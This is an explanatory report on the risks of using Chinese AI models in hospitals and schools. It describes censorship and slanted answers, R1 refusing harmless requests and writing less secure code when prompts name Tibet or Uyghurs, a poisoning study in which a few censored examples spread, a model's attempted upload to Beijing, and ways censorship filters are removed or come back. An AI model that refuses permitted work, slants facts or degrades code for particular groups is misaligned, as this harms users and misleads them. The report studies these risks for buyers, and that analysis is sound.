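The choice of Chinese script can change a model's answer. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability of "yes" was 0.91 when the question was in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, 0.06 in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 0.03 in English. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in the subject, but changing the characters without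 changing the meaning is a clean test.

### Can it spill over into other work?

The best-known evidence that censorship affects unrelated tasks is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. The company ran R1 from its weights and gave it 50 programming tasks, adding an irrelevant phrase about who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this wording, for 30,250 prompts in all.

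When prompts contained only the coding task, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. The rate rose to 27.2% when prompts added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models nearly always complied. In some of its refusals, R1 had already produced a detailed plan for the code.

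The Tibet figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from one of the 121 wordings. At 250 responses per wording, it represents about 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at baseline. If the responses were independent, chance alone would produce one or two gaps that large among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, which is stronger evidence, but it doesn't publish a rate for each. An AI model graded the programs, and it was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 that a person had checked.

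*SecDrift* (2026) found that naming an industry in the prompt had no significant effect on code security. It did not test political groups, so it neither confirms nor refutes CrowdStrike's result. R1 also returned code for only 43% of the study's prompts.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that a developer planted the weakness as a backdoor against groups that the Chinese state monitors, and the pattern supports that view. An increase of only eight percentage points would make a backdoor unreliable, and some of the flaws were obvious. In a follow-up test, for example, R1 built a website for Uyghurs that let anyone open the administrator's page without logging in.

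CrowdStrike suggests instead that training R1 to follow the party's line taught it negative associations with these groups, which then affected its work for them. Naseh and colleagues showed that such side effects can happen. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to about 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and to some on other political subjects. It also sometimes skipped its usual reasoning before answering science questions. This makes a side effect the more likely explanation, although it doesn't establish what happened when DeepSeek trained R1.

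A hospital would encounter this problem only if it or its supplier used the model to write software and the prompt mentioned one of these groups. A clinic for Tibetan refugees could do this unintentionally by describing itself in a request for an appointment website. CrowdStrike included "a healthcare provider" among the phrases it tested but gives no separate result for it.

### What this means for lessons and patients

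Researchers have tested the classroom subjects much more directly than the clinical ones:

| Task | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| History: the 1989 protests or Xinjiang | Refusals, false answers and slanted captions in several model families | Measured |
| Geography: Taiwan's status | Answers that change with language and script | Measured |
| Civics: organising a petition | Frequent refusals for Chinese cities, far fewer for others | Measured, but app filters may contribute |
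| Origins of the COVID-19 pandemic | Some slanted descriptions of mass testing in China | Conjecture |
| Transplant ethics, including organs from prisoners | False answers about Falun Gong in general | Conjecture |
| Health of Uyghurs and other minorities | False answers about Uyghurs in general | Conjecture |
| Summarising or translating letters | No censorship by R1, even of politically sensitive texts | Measured on political texts only |
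| Assigning diagnosis codes | None | Conjecture, with no effect expected |

Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no sign of censorship. If R1 can faithfully summarise a banned article about Tiananmen Square, it is unlikely to distort a letter about a knee replacement. A history tutor that works from passages chosen by the teacher may also be safer than one that answers from memory. However, the test used only one model, from January 2025, and later Qwen models have slanted their answers more.

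Clinical problems seem most likely where the model writes free text about a sensitive subject. For example, a doctor might ask it to draft a medical report for an asylum seeker who describes torture in a Xinjiang detention centre. The model could refuse, or soften the account by calling the centre a vocational school. None of the studies above tested such reports.

A hospital could check its routine work fairly cheaply by copying 300 old letters and changing only the patient's birthplace, religion or ethnic group in each copy. Clinical staff would compare the model's diagnosis codes and urgency ratings for each pair. Models can give different answers to the same letter, so staff should also run the originals twice to see how often that happens. If nothing differed in 300 pairs, the true rate of differences would probably be below 1%, at least for patients like those in the test.

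The problem can extend beyond topics about China. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites European tests in which Chinese models gave distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A modern history tutor could encounter these subjects every week, but a maths or reading tutor rarely will. *Should American Educators Use Chinese AI Models?* (davidpblross) calls the problem an "invisible curriculum" that no school board has reviewed. That is one educator's opinion, and the studies above did not measure what pupils came to believe.

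### Removing it by further training

The best-known attempt to remove the censorship is *R1 1776*, which the American AI company Perplexity released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them for further training of DeepSeek's R1. It did not disclose exactly where it got the correct answers. Perplexity reports that the new model matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

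Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found none of R1's refusals or stock answers. For 600 of the questions, they compared its answers with those they got from the original R1 after working around its censorship. One AI judge rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. R1 1776's errors included describing the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. A history teacher would still need to check its answers.

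Compression can also bring censorship back. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. Their attempts to find censored topics failed on the full-precision model, but a compressed copy gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position.

Hobbyists often use a cheaper method called abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusals in general. Ko tested an edited copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in the attempted upload to Beijing. It no longer refused questions about 1989, but its answers in English and in both Chinese scripts still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. A buyer might reasonably take an "uncensored" label to mean more than the removal of refusals.

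A four-sentence standing instruction worked much better on this subject. Ko scored answers from −1, for complete agreement with Beijing's position, to +1, for complete agreement with Taipei's, and the instruction raised the edited Qwen's score to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, that score measures agreement with a government, and a school may prefer a tutor that explains the dispute. An instruction about Taiwan also can't be expected to correct answers about Xinjiang.

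Casademunt and colleagues looked for more general remedies. Training Qwen3 to be honest about unrelated subjects was one of the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers, but no method they tried removed every falsehood. When asked to judge whether their own answers were false, the censored models did almost as well as an uncensored one. A school could use this kind of check to flag answers for a teacher.

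### What derivatives inherit

Derivatives don't always inherit the censorship, and studies of the same derivative disagree. DeepSeek made several smaller models by distillation, which means it trained existing models on the answers of its larger model, R1. One of them is based on Meta's Llama and has 70 billion weights. Naseh and colleagues found that this model censored only 0.15% of the questions that R1 had censored. Casademunt and colleagues dropped it from their study because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. But Rager and colleagues found signs of censorship training in it, and CrowdStrike found that political phrases often affected its code more than R1's.

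These results can all be true because the researchers measured different things. A model can lose the stock answers but keep weaker associations that show up only in other tasks. A derivative that passes a list of questions about Tiananmen Square may therefore still retain some of what it learned from its parent model.

A model fine-tuned directly from Chinese weights is more likely to keep the censorship. Wang describes a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 that repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. When companies outside China adapted a DeepSeek model, some tried and failed to remove the bias, and others didn't try.

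The origin of a bias can also be hard to trace. NVIDIA's model card for Bolt lists training data generated with Chinese models, which might explain its Simplified-character answers about Taiwan. But when Ko examined 740,000 Chinese-language web documents, those in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. Any model trained on web text could pick up the same pattern, even if its developer never used a Chinese model.

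### Western models have slants too

Defenders of Chinese models reply that American and European ones are biased too, and good evidence supports this. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between regions, but American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compares the behaviour of R1 and Elon Musk's chatbot.

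American models can also refuse harmless political requests. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found this in Meta's Llama 3.1 as well as in R1. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests overall and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, while DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

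Models from several countries are more likely to avoid questions about their own country's politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models refused many questions about political figures when asked in Russian, and that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Some of these refusals may not be censorship, because the study also counted it as a refusal when a model had no information about a politician.

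No country of origin guarantees a neutral tutor, but Chinese models tend to be biased in the same direction. Their developers face legal penalties if their public services contradict the official line on specified subjects, whereas American developers have no common official line to follow. A school that switches from DeepSeek to Qwen may therefore keep much of the same slant on Xinjiang. Teachers can compare models for their syllabus by asking each one thirty of their own questions in every language their pupils use. They need to read the answers in full because even the most slanted ones may look like good schoolwork.

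## What do the restrictions on Huawei and Kaspersky teach?

Governments restricted Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky mainly because the companies could later harm customers through updates and support. They did not wait for public proof that any of the three had sabotaged a product. A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own servers cuts off most of that access, so this concern applies less to weights than to network equipment. But a Chinese model inside a purchased product is harder to find than a Huawei router, and the hospital may never learn it is there.

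### The 2012 warning

Huawei and ZTE make network equipment, including the base stations that connect mobile phones. In October 2012, after a long investigation of both companies, the leaders of the US House intelligence committee published *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012). They argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to misuse telecommunications companies. The committee had asked Huawei and ZTE about their ownership, finances and internal Communist Party committees, and found the answers evasive. It advised government agencies and private network operators to avoid both suppliers, although it had not tried to find technical weaknesses in their equipment.

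ZTE objected to this in a statement that the news site Converge Digest reprinted. The company said the committee had focused too narrowly on where vendors were based instead of how secure their equipment was. It also said the committee had ignored Western vendors and their Chinese manufacturing partners, which supplied most of the equipment in American networks.

ZTE had a point, since a badly made Western router can endanger a network too. But a manufacturer that supplies updates can change its equipment after it has been tested, so a network operator also has to judge who controls the manufacturer. The more control the manufacturer keeps after the sale, the more that judgement should count.

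### Britain's inspection centre

Britain let its phone companies buy from Huawei but inspected the equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supervised the technical work. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

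The inspectors had more access than any hospital will get to a commercial product. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, Huawei had approved the centre's new building to hold all of the company's source code, the human-readable text of its programs. The centre had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. Yet the board, which included government officials and a senior Huawei executive, could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

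The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* explains why access to Huawei's code was not enough. The inspectors first had to show that the software running in British networks came from the code they had read. By the end of 2019, they had done this for eight product builds, each of which took a special project. They also found five versions of the same 5G base station in use at four phone companies. Huawei said all five came from a global product line, but the inspectors had no evidence of that, so they could not rely on inspections in other countries.

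The code itself was poor. The inspectors found many kinds of basic errors, including serious flaws in public-facing equipment. When Huawei fixed those flaws, it introduced another major one. The NCSC said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, and it knew of no case of them being exploited in Britain. It still considered them dangerous because many kinds of attackers could use them.

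Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) highlights a similar sentence about state interference from the previous year's report and calls for common security standards across the industry. The NCSC thought inspection was working. It could give even limited assurance only because the centre had made Huawei's defects fairly well understood. Few buyers knew as much about the defects in other suppliers' equipment.

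DeepSeek publishes the same official files for everybody, so a checksum can confirm in minutes that a buyer's copy is authentic. The equivalent check on Huawei's software took the Banbury team a project. Inspecting the model itself is harder, because nobody can read weights as specialists read source code. Banbury's inspectors could give only limited assurance about code they could read, so a buyer should be suspicious of anyone who offers full assurance about a model.

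### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020, the British government decided that Huawei could keep a limited role in 5G networks, outside their most sensitive parts. It reversed the decision on 14 July. According to Johnston (2020), in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*, phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment from January 2021 and had to remove their existing equipment by 2027. This was expected to add £2bn to the cost of building the network.

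In May, the United States had tightened its sanctions on Huawei. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the NCSC advised that these sanctions made the risk of keeping Huawei in 5G networks too great. The inspectors had not discovered a backdoor between January and July. Huawei had already begun to replace American components in its products, and the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* says the NCSC feared the new rules would leave it and the centre unable to give enough assurance about some products.

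The sanctions also delayed some of the inspectors' purchases of testing tools, because their centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which the United States had put on its Entity List. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company to keep it running.

A hospital could face the same kind of reversal with an AI model that had passed all its tests. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, and Washington could add restrictions on other developers for reasons unrelated to hospital use. New sanctions could leave the hospital's software supplier unwilling to maintain a product built on the model, or unable to offer the next version, even though the model file the hospital already holds would not change.

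### Europe's written criteria

European governments tried to judge suppliers more systematically. In January 2020, EU member states and the European Commission agreed on the 5G toolbox, a set of recommended measures for protecting mobile networks. Some are technical, such as stricter control over who can log in to network equipment. Under others, each country should assess the risk profile of its suppliers and keep high-risk ones out of sensitive parts of the network.

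The criteria for that assessment come from a joint EU study published in October 2019. Governments consider how likely a foreign state is to interfere with the supplier. The study points to close links between the supplier and its government, the laws of its home country, the lack of democratic or legal checks there, the company's ownership, and the state's ability to pressure it. Governments also consider whether the supplier can keep delivering, and how good its products and security practices are.

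Written criteria are better than a list of banned names, because a supplier can see what it would have to change and a court can check whether officials followed them. But they don't guarantee consistent decisions. The EU's 5G security toolbox is not binding, and in June 2023 the European Commission reported that only ten member states had used it to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. The Commission has since proposed wider and stricter supplier rules.

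For downloaded weights, the criteria about foreign interference matter mainly while the developer is training the model and when the buyer decides whether to take the next release. They matter much less in between because the developer cannot access the downloaded file. The criterion about continued supply may deserve more attention than it gets. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max as a hosted service shows that a developer can stop publishing its best weights without any government forcing it to.

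### How telecom rules reached schools and clinics

American restrictions on Huawei affected schools and clinics through their funding. The Universal Service Fund, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees, subsidises internet access for schools and libraries through its E-Rate programme, and for rural health care providers through another. In November 2019, the FCC voted to bar recipients from spending this money on equipment or services from any company it considers a threat to national security. It formally designated Huawei and ZTE as such threats in June 2020.

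The restriction covers maintenance as well as purchases. A school district that already owned a Huawei switch could keep it, but could no longer use E-Rate money to maintain it.

Federal grants carry a similar condition. Since August 2020, the regulation 2 CFR 200.216 has barred recipients of federal grants or loans from spending the money on certain Chinese equipment and services. These include Huawei and ZTE network equipment and, for some security purposes, cameras and radios from three other companies. The rule also applies to systems that use such equipment as a substantial or essential component. A university hospital with a federal research grant therefore has to check the components of any system it buys with that grant, although the rule does not cover its other income.

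Regulators wrote both rules for communications equipment, but the same method could work for AI. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) doubts that a ban on downloading weights would be lawful in the United States, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models applies to government purchasing. A public hospital or school is more exposed to such rules than a private company because so much of its funding comes with conditions. If Congress extended the grant rule to AI models, a hospital would need a bill of materials for each product.

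### The cost of removing equipment late

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2026 that carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after the 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked. Congress later ordered them to remove it and agreed to cover the cost.

Sharma reports that Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, which would have covered about 38% of the approved costs after they grew to $4.98 billion. Congress then had to find another $3 billion. Six years after the effort began, the carriers had still not finished. Canada has been slow too. *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment* (Legree, 2026) reported on 3 December that two of the country's largest phone companies would not commit to the government's original deadline.

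Much of the delay comes from physical work. In Britain, Huawei's equipment relied on an old operating system that was about to lose its maker's normal support, so phone companies had to update or replace a very large number of circuit boards. The boards were spread across the country, and engineers often had to visit them in person. The companies had dealt with 17% of the boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% still to do. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this progress remarkable, given the pandemic.

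Sharma notes that there is still no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor to spy. Supporters of removal can reply that they were buying insurance, and that a hostile state would save such access for a crisis. The lack of a confirmed case doesn't refute that argument, but it means nobody can say how much harm the $4.98 billion prevented. The case for acting early is stronger, because a carrier that chose another supplier in 2013 got the same protection and paid for its network only once.

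### Kaspersky and the problem of updates

Kaspersky is a Moscow company best known for antivirus software. Few products give a supplier more access to a computer than an antivirus program, which reads nearly every file, can delete or change files, sends suspicious ones to its maker for analysis, and receives updates many times a day.

In September 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal civilian agencies 90 days to begin removing Kaspersky's products. The department cited antivirus software's access to the computers it runs on, ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let intelligence agencies demand help from companies. It did not publish evidence that Kaspersky had misused its access.

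That autumn, Kaspersky confirmed an incident that showed how this access could expose sensitive files. In 2014, its software had flagged files on an American's home computer as malicious and copied them to the company, as antivirus software normally does. The files included secret hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Kaspersky said it deleted them once its analysts realised what they were, and denied giving them to anyone.

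Kaspersky offered to let outsiders review its source code and moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland. Neither step satisfied the US government. Kaspersky could still send customers new code after a review. Congress passed its own ban, which Kaspersky challenged in court as an unconstitutional punishment. In November 2018, a federal appeals court disagreed and treated the ban as a precaution, so Congress did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

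The following month, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It created a standing procedure for excluding suppliers from federal purchasing, so officials would not need a new law for each company. A 2026 order now restricts civilian agencies' purchases from DeepSeek.

In June 2024, the Commerce Department went beyond government purchasing and banned Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States. New sales had to stop in July, and updates at the end of September. The department was also concerned that customers might unknowingly install Kaspersky's code in products sold under another company's name. Suppliers of AI products create the same problem when they rename a model derived from a Chinese one.

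Stopping updates enforced the ban effectively because antivirus software soon becomes useless if it cannot recognise new threats. The same order would have almost no effect on downloaded model weights.

The Kaspersky case applies much more closely to DeepSeek's app and hosted service, where the company still receives users' data and controls every update. A hospital that accepts the reasoning behind the 2017 order should not send patient records to such a service, even if the model has passed every test.

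### The Contec patient monitors

The closest precedent in health care involves the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese company's bedside monitor for heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. On 30 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the monitor contained a backdoor.

CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes tests of three versions of the patient monitor's built-in software. All three contained the same fixed internet address, which belonged to a university, not Contec. One function could connect to that address, copy whatever files it found there and overwrite the monitor's software. It did not check the files or record what had changed. The monitor also sent patient data to the address. When CISA's staff set up a fake patient on a simulated network, the monitor began sending the data as soon as it started.

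CISA considered this very unlikely to be an ordinary update system, because manufacturers normally verify updates and track versions. The agency saw the monitor try to reach the university's address but saw no communication from the university. Contec sent two revised versions of the software during the investigation, and the later one still contained the function.

The security company Claroty took a monitor apart and concluded instead that Contec had most likely designed it badly. The manuals from Contec and its resellers print the address and tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. In a hospital that follows the instructions, the monitors connect to that computer on the internal network. Claroty could start the update function only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was switching on. Contec should have used an address reserved for private networks.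 Because it chose a public one, monitors in a hospital with a different setup could send patient data to the open internet.

Claroty has the better argument about intent, because the manual lists the address and a spy would be unlikely to publish it. CISA was still right about the danger, since whoever controlled that address could receive patient data and might be able to replace the monitor's software. Claroty agreed that hospitals should treat the problem as a priority.

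They could do so without settling the dispute. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told hospitals to unplug the network cable, turn off any wireless connection and use the monitor only at the bedside. Staff who relied on watching patients from another room had to stop using it. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) reports that a patch Contec issued that July removed the monitor's networking altogether. The agency knew of no injuries or security incidents linked to the flaws.

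State officials treated the matter as a question about China. In June 2025, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2025) announced legal action against Contec, alleging that it had hidden serious security problems. In March 2026, the governor of Texas ordered a review of Chinese medical devices. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas Governor orders cybersecurity audit of Chinese medical devices* (2026) reports that health agencies and public universities had to list every device in their state-owned medical facilities that could send data over a network or accept remote access. That list would have been useful wherever the devices were made.

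Like the Contec case, the argument over Qwen3.8's attempted upload to Beijing involves a suspicious address, an innocent explanation and no proof of intent. Investigators could read the Contec monitor's code and check its manual, but a model has no manual listing the addresses it might try to contact, so the dispute about Qwen may never be settled as clearly. A hospital can contain both problems by blocking outgoing traffic.

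### Comparing equipment with weights

The four products differ most in what the supplier can still do after the sale:

| Feature | Huawei base station | Kaspersky antivirus | Contec monitor | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote updates | Large patches from the manufacturer | Automatic, many times a day | Could fetch new software from a fixed address | None, unless the buyer or its contractor installs a new file |
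| Continuing supplier access | Through patches and technical support | Receives suspicious files | No confirmed access, but the device sends data to a fixed address | None for the developer. A contractor may have a remote login |
| Tracing | A known object at a known site | Usually listed by name, but sometimes inside other products | Sometimes sold under another brand | Easy for official files, hard for renamed derivatives |
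| Replacement | Years, with site visits | Days to weeks for one organisation | A new device, or local use only | Minutes to swap the file, then weeks or months of testing |
| Inspection | Approved staff with the manufacturer's cooperation | Reviewers at the company's invitation | Anyone who buys one can extract the code | Anyone can test the files, but nobody can fully read them |
| Use without an outside connection | Impossible | Possible, but soon out of date | Possible at the bedside | Possible for most tasks |

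The last row explains much of the difference. A base station exists to carry other people's traffic, so a phone company cannot protect itself by disconnecting it. An attacker who controlled enough base stations could shut down a network. By contrast, a model that summarises letters works just as well on a server with no internet connection, and if it fails, the hospital's phones still work.

Open weights are also easier to inspect independently than Huawei's equipment. The Banbury centre depended on Huawei for equipment to test, and in 2020 Huawei was late in meeting six of the centre's nine hardware requests, although the delays did not harm its work that year. A laboratory can test Kimi K3.1 Pro by downloading the public file without telling Moonshot, so Moonshot cannot give it a cleaner version than everyone else gets.

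The buyer loses these advantages if, for instance, it lets a contractor install new weights every month or gives an agent access to email. Compressed and fine-tuned copies also recreate the problem the Banbury inspectors had with five versions of one base station.

### The House committees' argument

The two House committees think AI models are following the same path as Huawei's equipment and DJI's drones. On their account, a cheap Chinese product spreads because it solves real problems, and the government responds only after removal has become expensive. Police forces, farmers and power companies, for example, had widely adopted DJI's drones before the federal government restricted new drone models in December 2025. The committees believe AI models are harder to deal with, because workers can find a radio on a tower but may not recognise a renamed model inside another product.

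The committees are right about tracing, but equipment is harder to trace than they suggest. Contec's monitors also reached hospitals under the name Epsimed MN-120, and the FDA's warning lists a device identifier only for the Contec version. Hospital staff could still compare the two devices side by side, which they cannot do with a model that runs on a supplier's servers.

The best reply is that a forgotten model gives its developer less access than a forgotten radio does. A Huawei base station that stays in a network may still receive the manufacturer's patches. An overlooked Qwen derivative in a physiotherapy product gives Alibaba no connection to the hospital, as long as the product runs on isolated servers. The derivative may keep its censorship, its security weaknesses and, in the worst case, a backdoor. Those are good reasons to find it, but Alibaba cannot alter that copy to make it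 worse. Sharma similarly argues that vendors lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that the comparison with telecom equipment fails for the files themselves.

The committees also say that replacing derivatives can take months of work. That sounds plausible for a product with many parts, and it is still far quicker than removing Huawei's radios. To replace the model in the referral assistant, the hospital would install another one, repeat any fine-tuning, run its test letters again and recheck the monitoring software. The work would go much faster if the hospital had kept its test letters and fine-tuning data. If a supplier runs the assistant, the hospital has to wait for the supplier to make the change.

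Sharma thinks the comparison with Huawei holds for a different risk, dependence on the supplier's next product. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national phone network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Chinese AI companies now offer free weights alongside paid cloud services, and the Chinese government promotes training programmes and domestic chips to go with them. A country can keep the weights indefinitely, but it may still need the company for the next version.

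Sharma calls this dependence shallow for now because a ministry that can switch to an American model next quarter is not yet locked in. A hospital that uses one Chinese model for one task is in the same position. Switching becomes harder as the hospital adds products that rely on the same model family, tunes them on its own records and trains its staff to work around that family's particular mistakes. Rural carriers became dependent in a similar way in the years after 2012, through a series of affordable purchases.

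## Which governments restrict Chinese models, and do the rules reach downloaded weights?

Most governments that restrict Chinese AI have acted against DeepSeek's app or hosted service. A US order of July 2026 goes further and covers DeepSeek's models and other companies' products built on them, but it applies to federal civilian agencies and not to private hospitals or local schools. The Czech Republic, by contrast, exempted DeepSeek models that an organisation runs locally. Very few of the restrictions mention Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, so a buyer can often comply by switching from one Chinese model to another.

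### The American order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. It acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that gave officials a standing procedure for excluding suppliers. The order became public on 20 October, when DHS published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

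According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must keep DeepSeek and its affiliates off their approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also immediately remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", unless they ask for an exception. Until they finish the removal, DHS encourages them to monitor network traffic, keep more detailed logs and add controls to prevent data from leaving.

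An agency has 60 days to request an exception. It must give a compelling reason, such as harm to mission-critical work, and describe any other protections it could use instead. The cybersecurity agency CISA then approves or refuses the request in writing. Bot Mutiny points out that DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days. The deadline was 22 September, four weeks before publication, if the count began on the date of the order, or 19 December if it began on publication. Agencies may have received the order in July, but a supplier that first read about it in October could have missed the chance to help its customer request an exception.

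DHS's published reasons apply much more to the app and the hosted service than to downloaded weights. DHS notes that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies wide access to private companies' systems. It also warns that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts, and that users could send sensitive data to China by typing prompts into its applications. A hospital that runs the weights on its own isolated server does not send account information or prompts to DeepSeek.

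Only one of the reasons reported in Bot Mutiny is about the model files themselves. DHS writes that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The security research it then cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the weights. DHS also reviewed evidence from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the interagency body that recommended the order, so its full case may be stronger than the published summary. Based on the public evidence, though, CAISI's agent-hijacking tests are a better reason to keep DeepSeek's older models away from federal email than anything in that summary.

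### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could mean

DeepSeek's official weights are a DeepSeek product in the ordinary sense, so a federal agency should assume that the order covers them even on an offline machine. Products from other companies are harder to judge because the published order doesn't define "implementations". The table applies the order's wording to six products that a federal hospital might own.

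| Product | Connection to DeepSeek | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's service | Depends on the company every time someone uses it | Yes |
| Letter summariser that runs V4.1-Flash on American servers | Runs DeepSeek's official weights | Almost certainly |
| Research tool built on Perplexity's R1 1776 | Runs DeepSeek's weights after further training | Probably |
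| Coding assistant built on DeepSeek's distilled Llama model | Runs Meta's weights, which DeepSeek trained further | Probably |
| American model trained partly on text that a DeepSeek model generated | Contains none of DeepSeek's weights | Unclear |
| Appointment system whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code | Contains no AI model at all | Unclear |

The last two products matter because they are common. Read literally, "developed using" could cover every program written with DeepSeek's help, even if the finished program has no link to the company. No agency could identify all of those programs, and removing them would not stop prompts from being sent to China. DHS probably meant products that run a DeepSeek model or call DeepSeek's service. A supplier would still be unwise to promise compliance based on that guess, and a federal buyer should ask separately about the model in the product,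 the data used to train it and the tools used to write the software.

The order also names only one company, so an agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen, whose developer is subject to the same Chinese laws and keeps its training data secret, as DeepSeek does. An agency that chose R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by mistake would still be using a DeepSeek product, because DeepSeek trained that version.

### Federal hospitals, contractors and everyone else

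The order applies to the Department of Veterans Affairs, a federal civilian agency whose roughly 170 medical centres make up one of the largest hospital systems in the country. It also covers the Indian Health Service, the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health, and the schools that the Bureau of Indian Education runs itself. A veterans' hospital that had installed the referral assistant with DeepSeek weights would have to remove it or persuade CISA that isolation made it safe enough.

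Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). County hospitals and school districts may too, unless their state bans it. The federal order also doesn't apply to federal grants, so a university with a federal research grant doesn't have to remove DeepSeek from its laboratories.

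The law firm PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes a standard federal contract clause that bars contractors from supplying products prohibited by an order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), or using them to perform the contract. Contractors must also keep checking SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders. If an order covered DeepSeek, a private hospital treating veterans under a contract with this clause could not use a DeepSeek tool in that work, although it could use the same tool for its other patients. Few hospitals would find that separation practical, because they usually keep all patients' records in one system, and a tool that reads incoming letters would generally have to process each letter to identify whether it concerns a veteran.

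An order's reach also depends on which agency issues it. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that, under the act, DHS can exclude suppliers from civilian agencies, the Defense Department from defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from intelligence agencies. The intelligence office's order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, covered intelligence agencies but did not stop a veterans' hospital from keeping the company's products. The DeepSeek order, by contrast, exempts national security systems.

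### Defence, intelligence and energy

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, already covered many of the systems that the DHS order leaves out. It restricts DeepSeek on the national security systems of intelligence agencies. It also requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer, and restricts contractors' use of that AI in defence work.

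The defence provision defines the banned technology by its developer, so it seems to cover a downloaded copy as clearly as the app. That affects health care and education directly, because the Defense Department runs military hospitals and schools for service members' children. The broad wording also makes more sense for a military hospital than it would for a county clinic, because the hospital is a likelier target for a backdoor.

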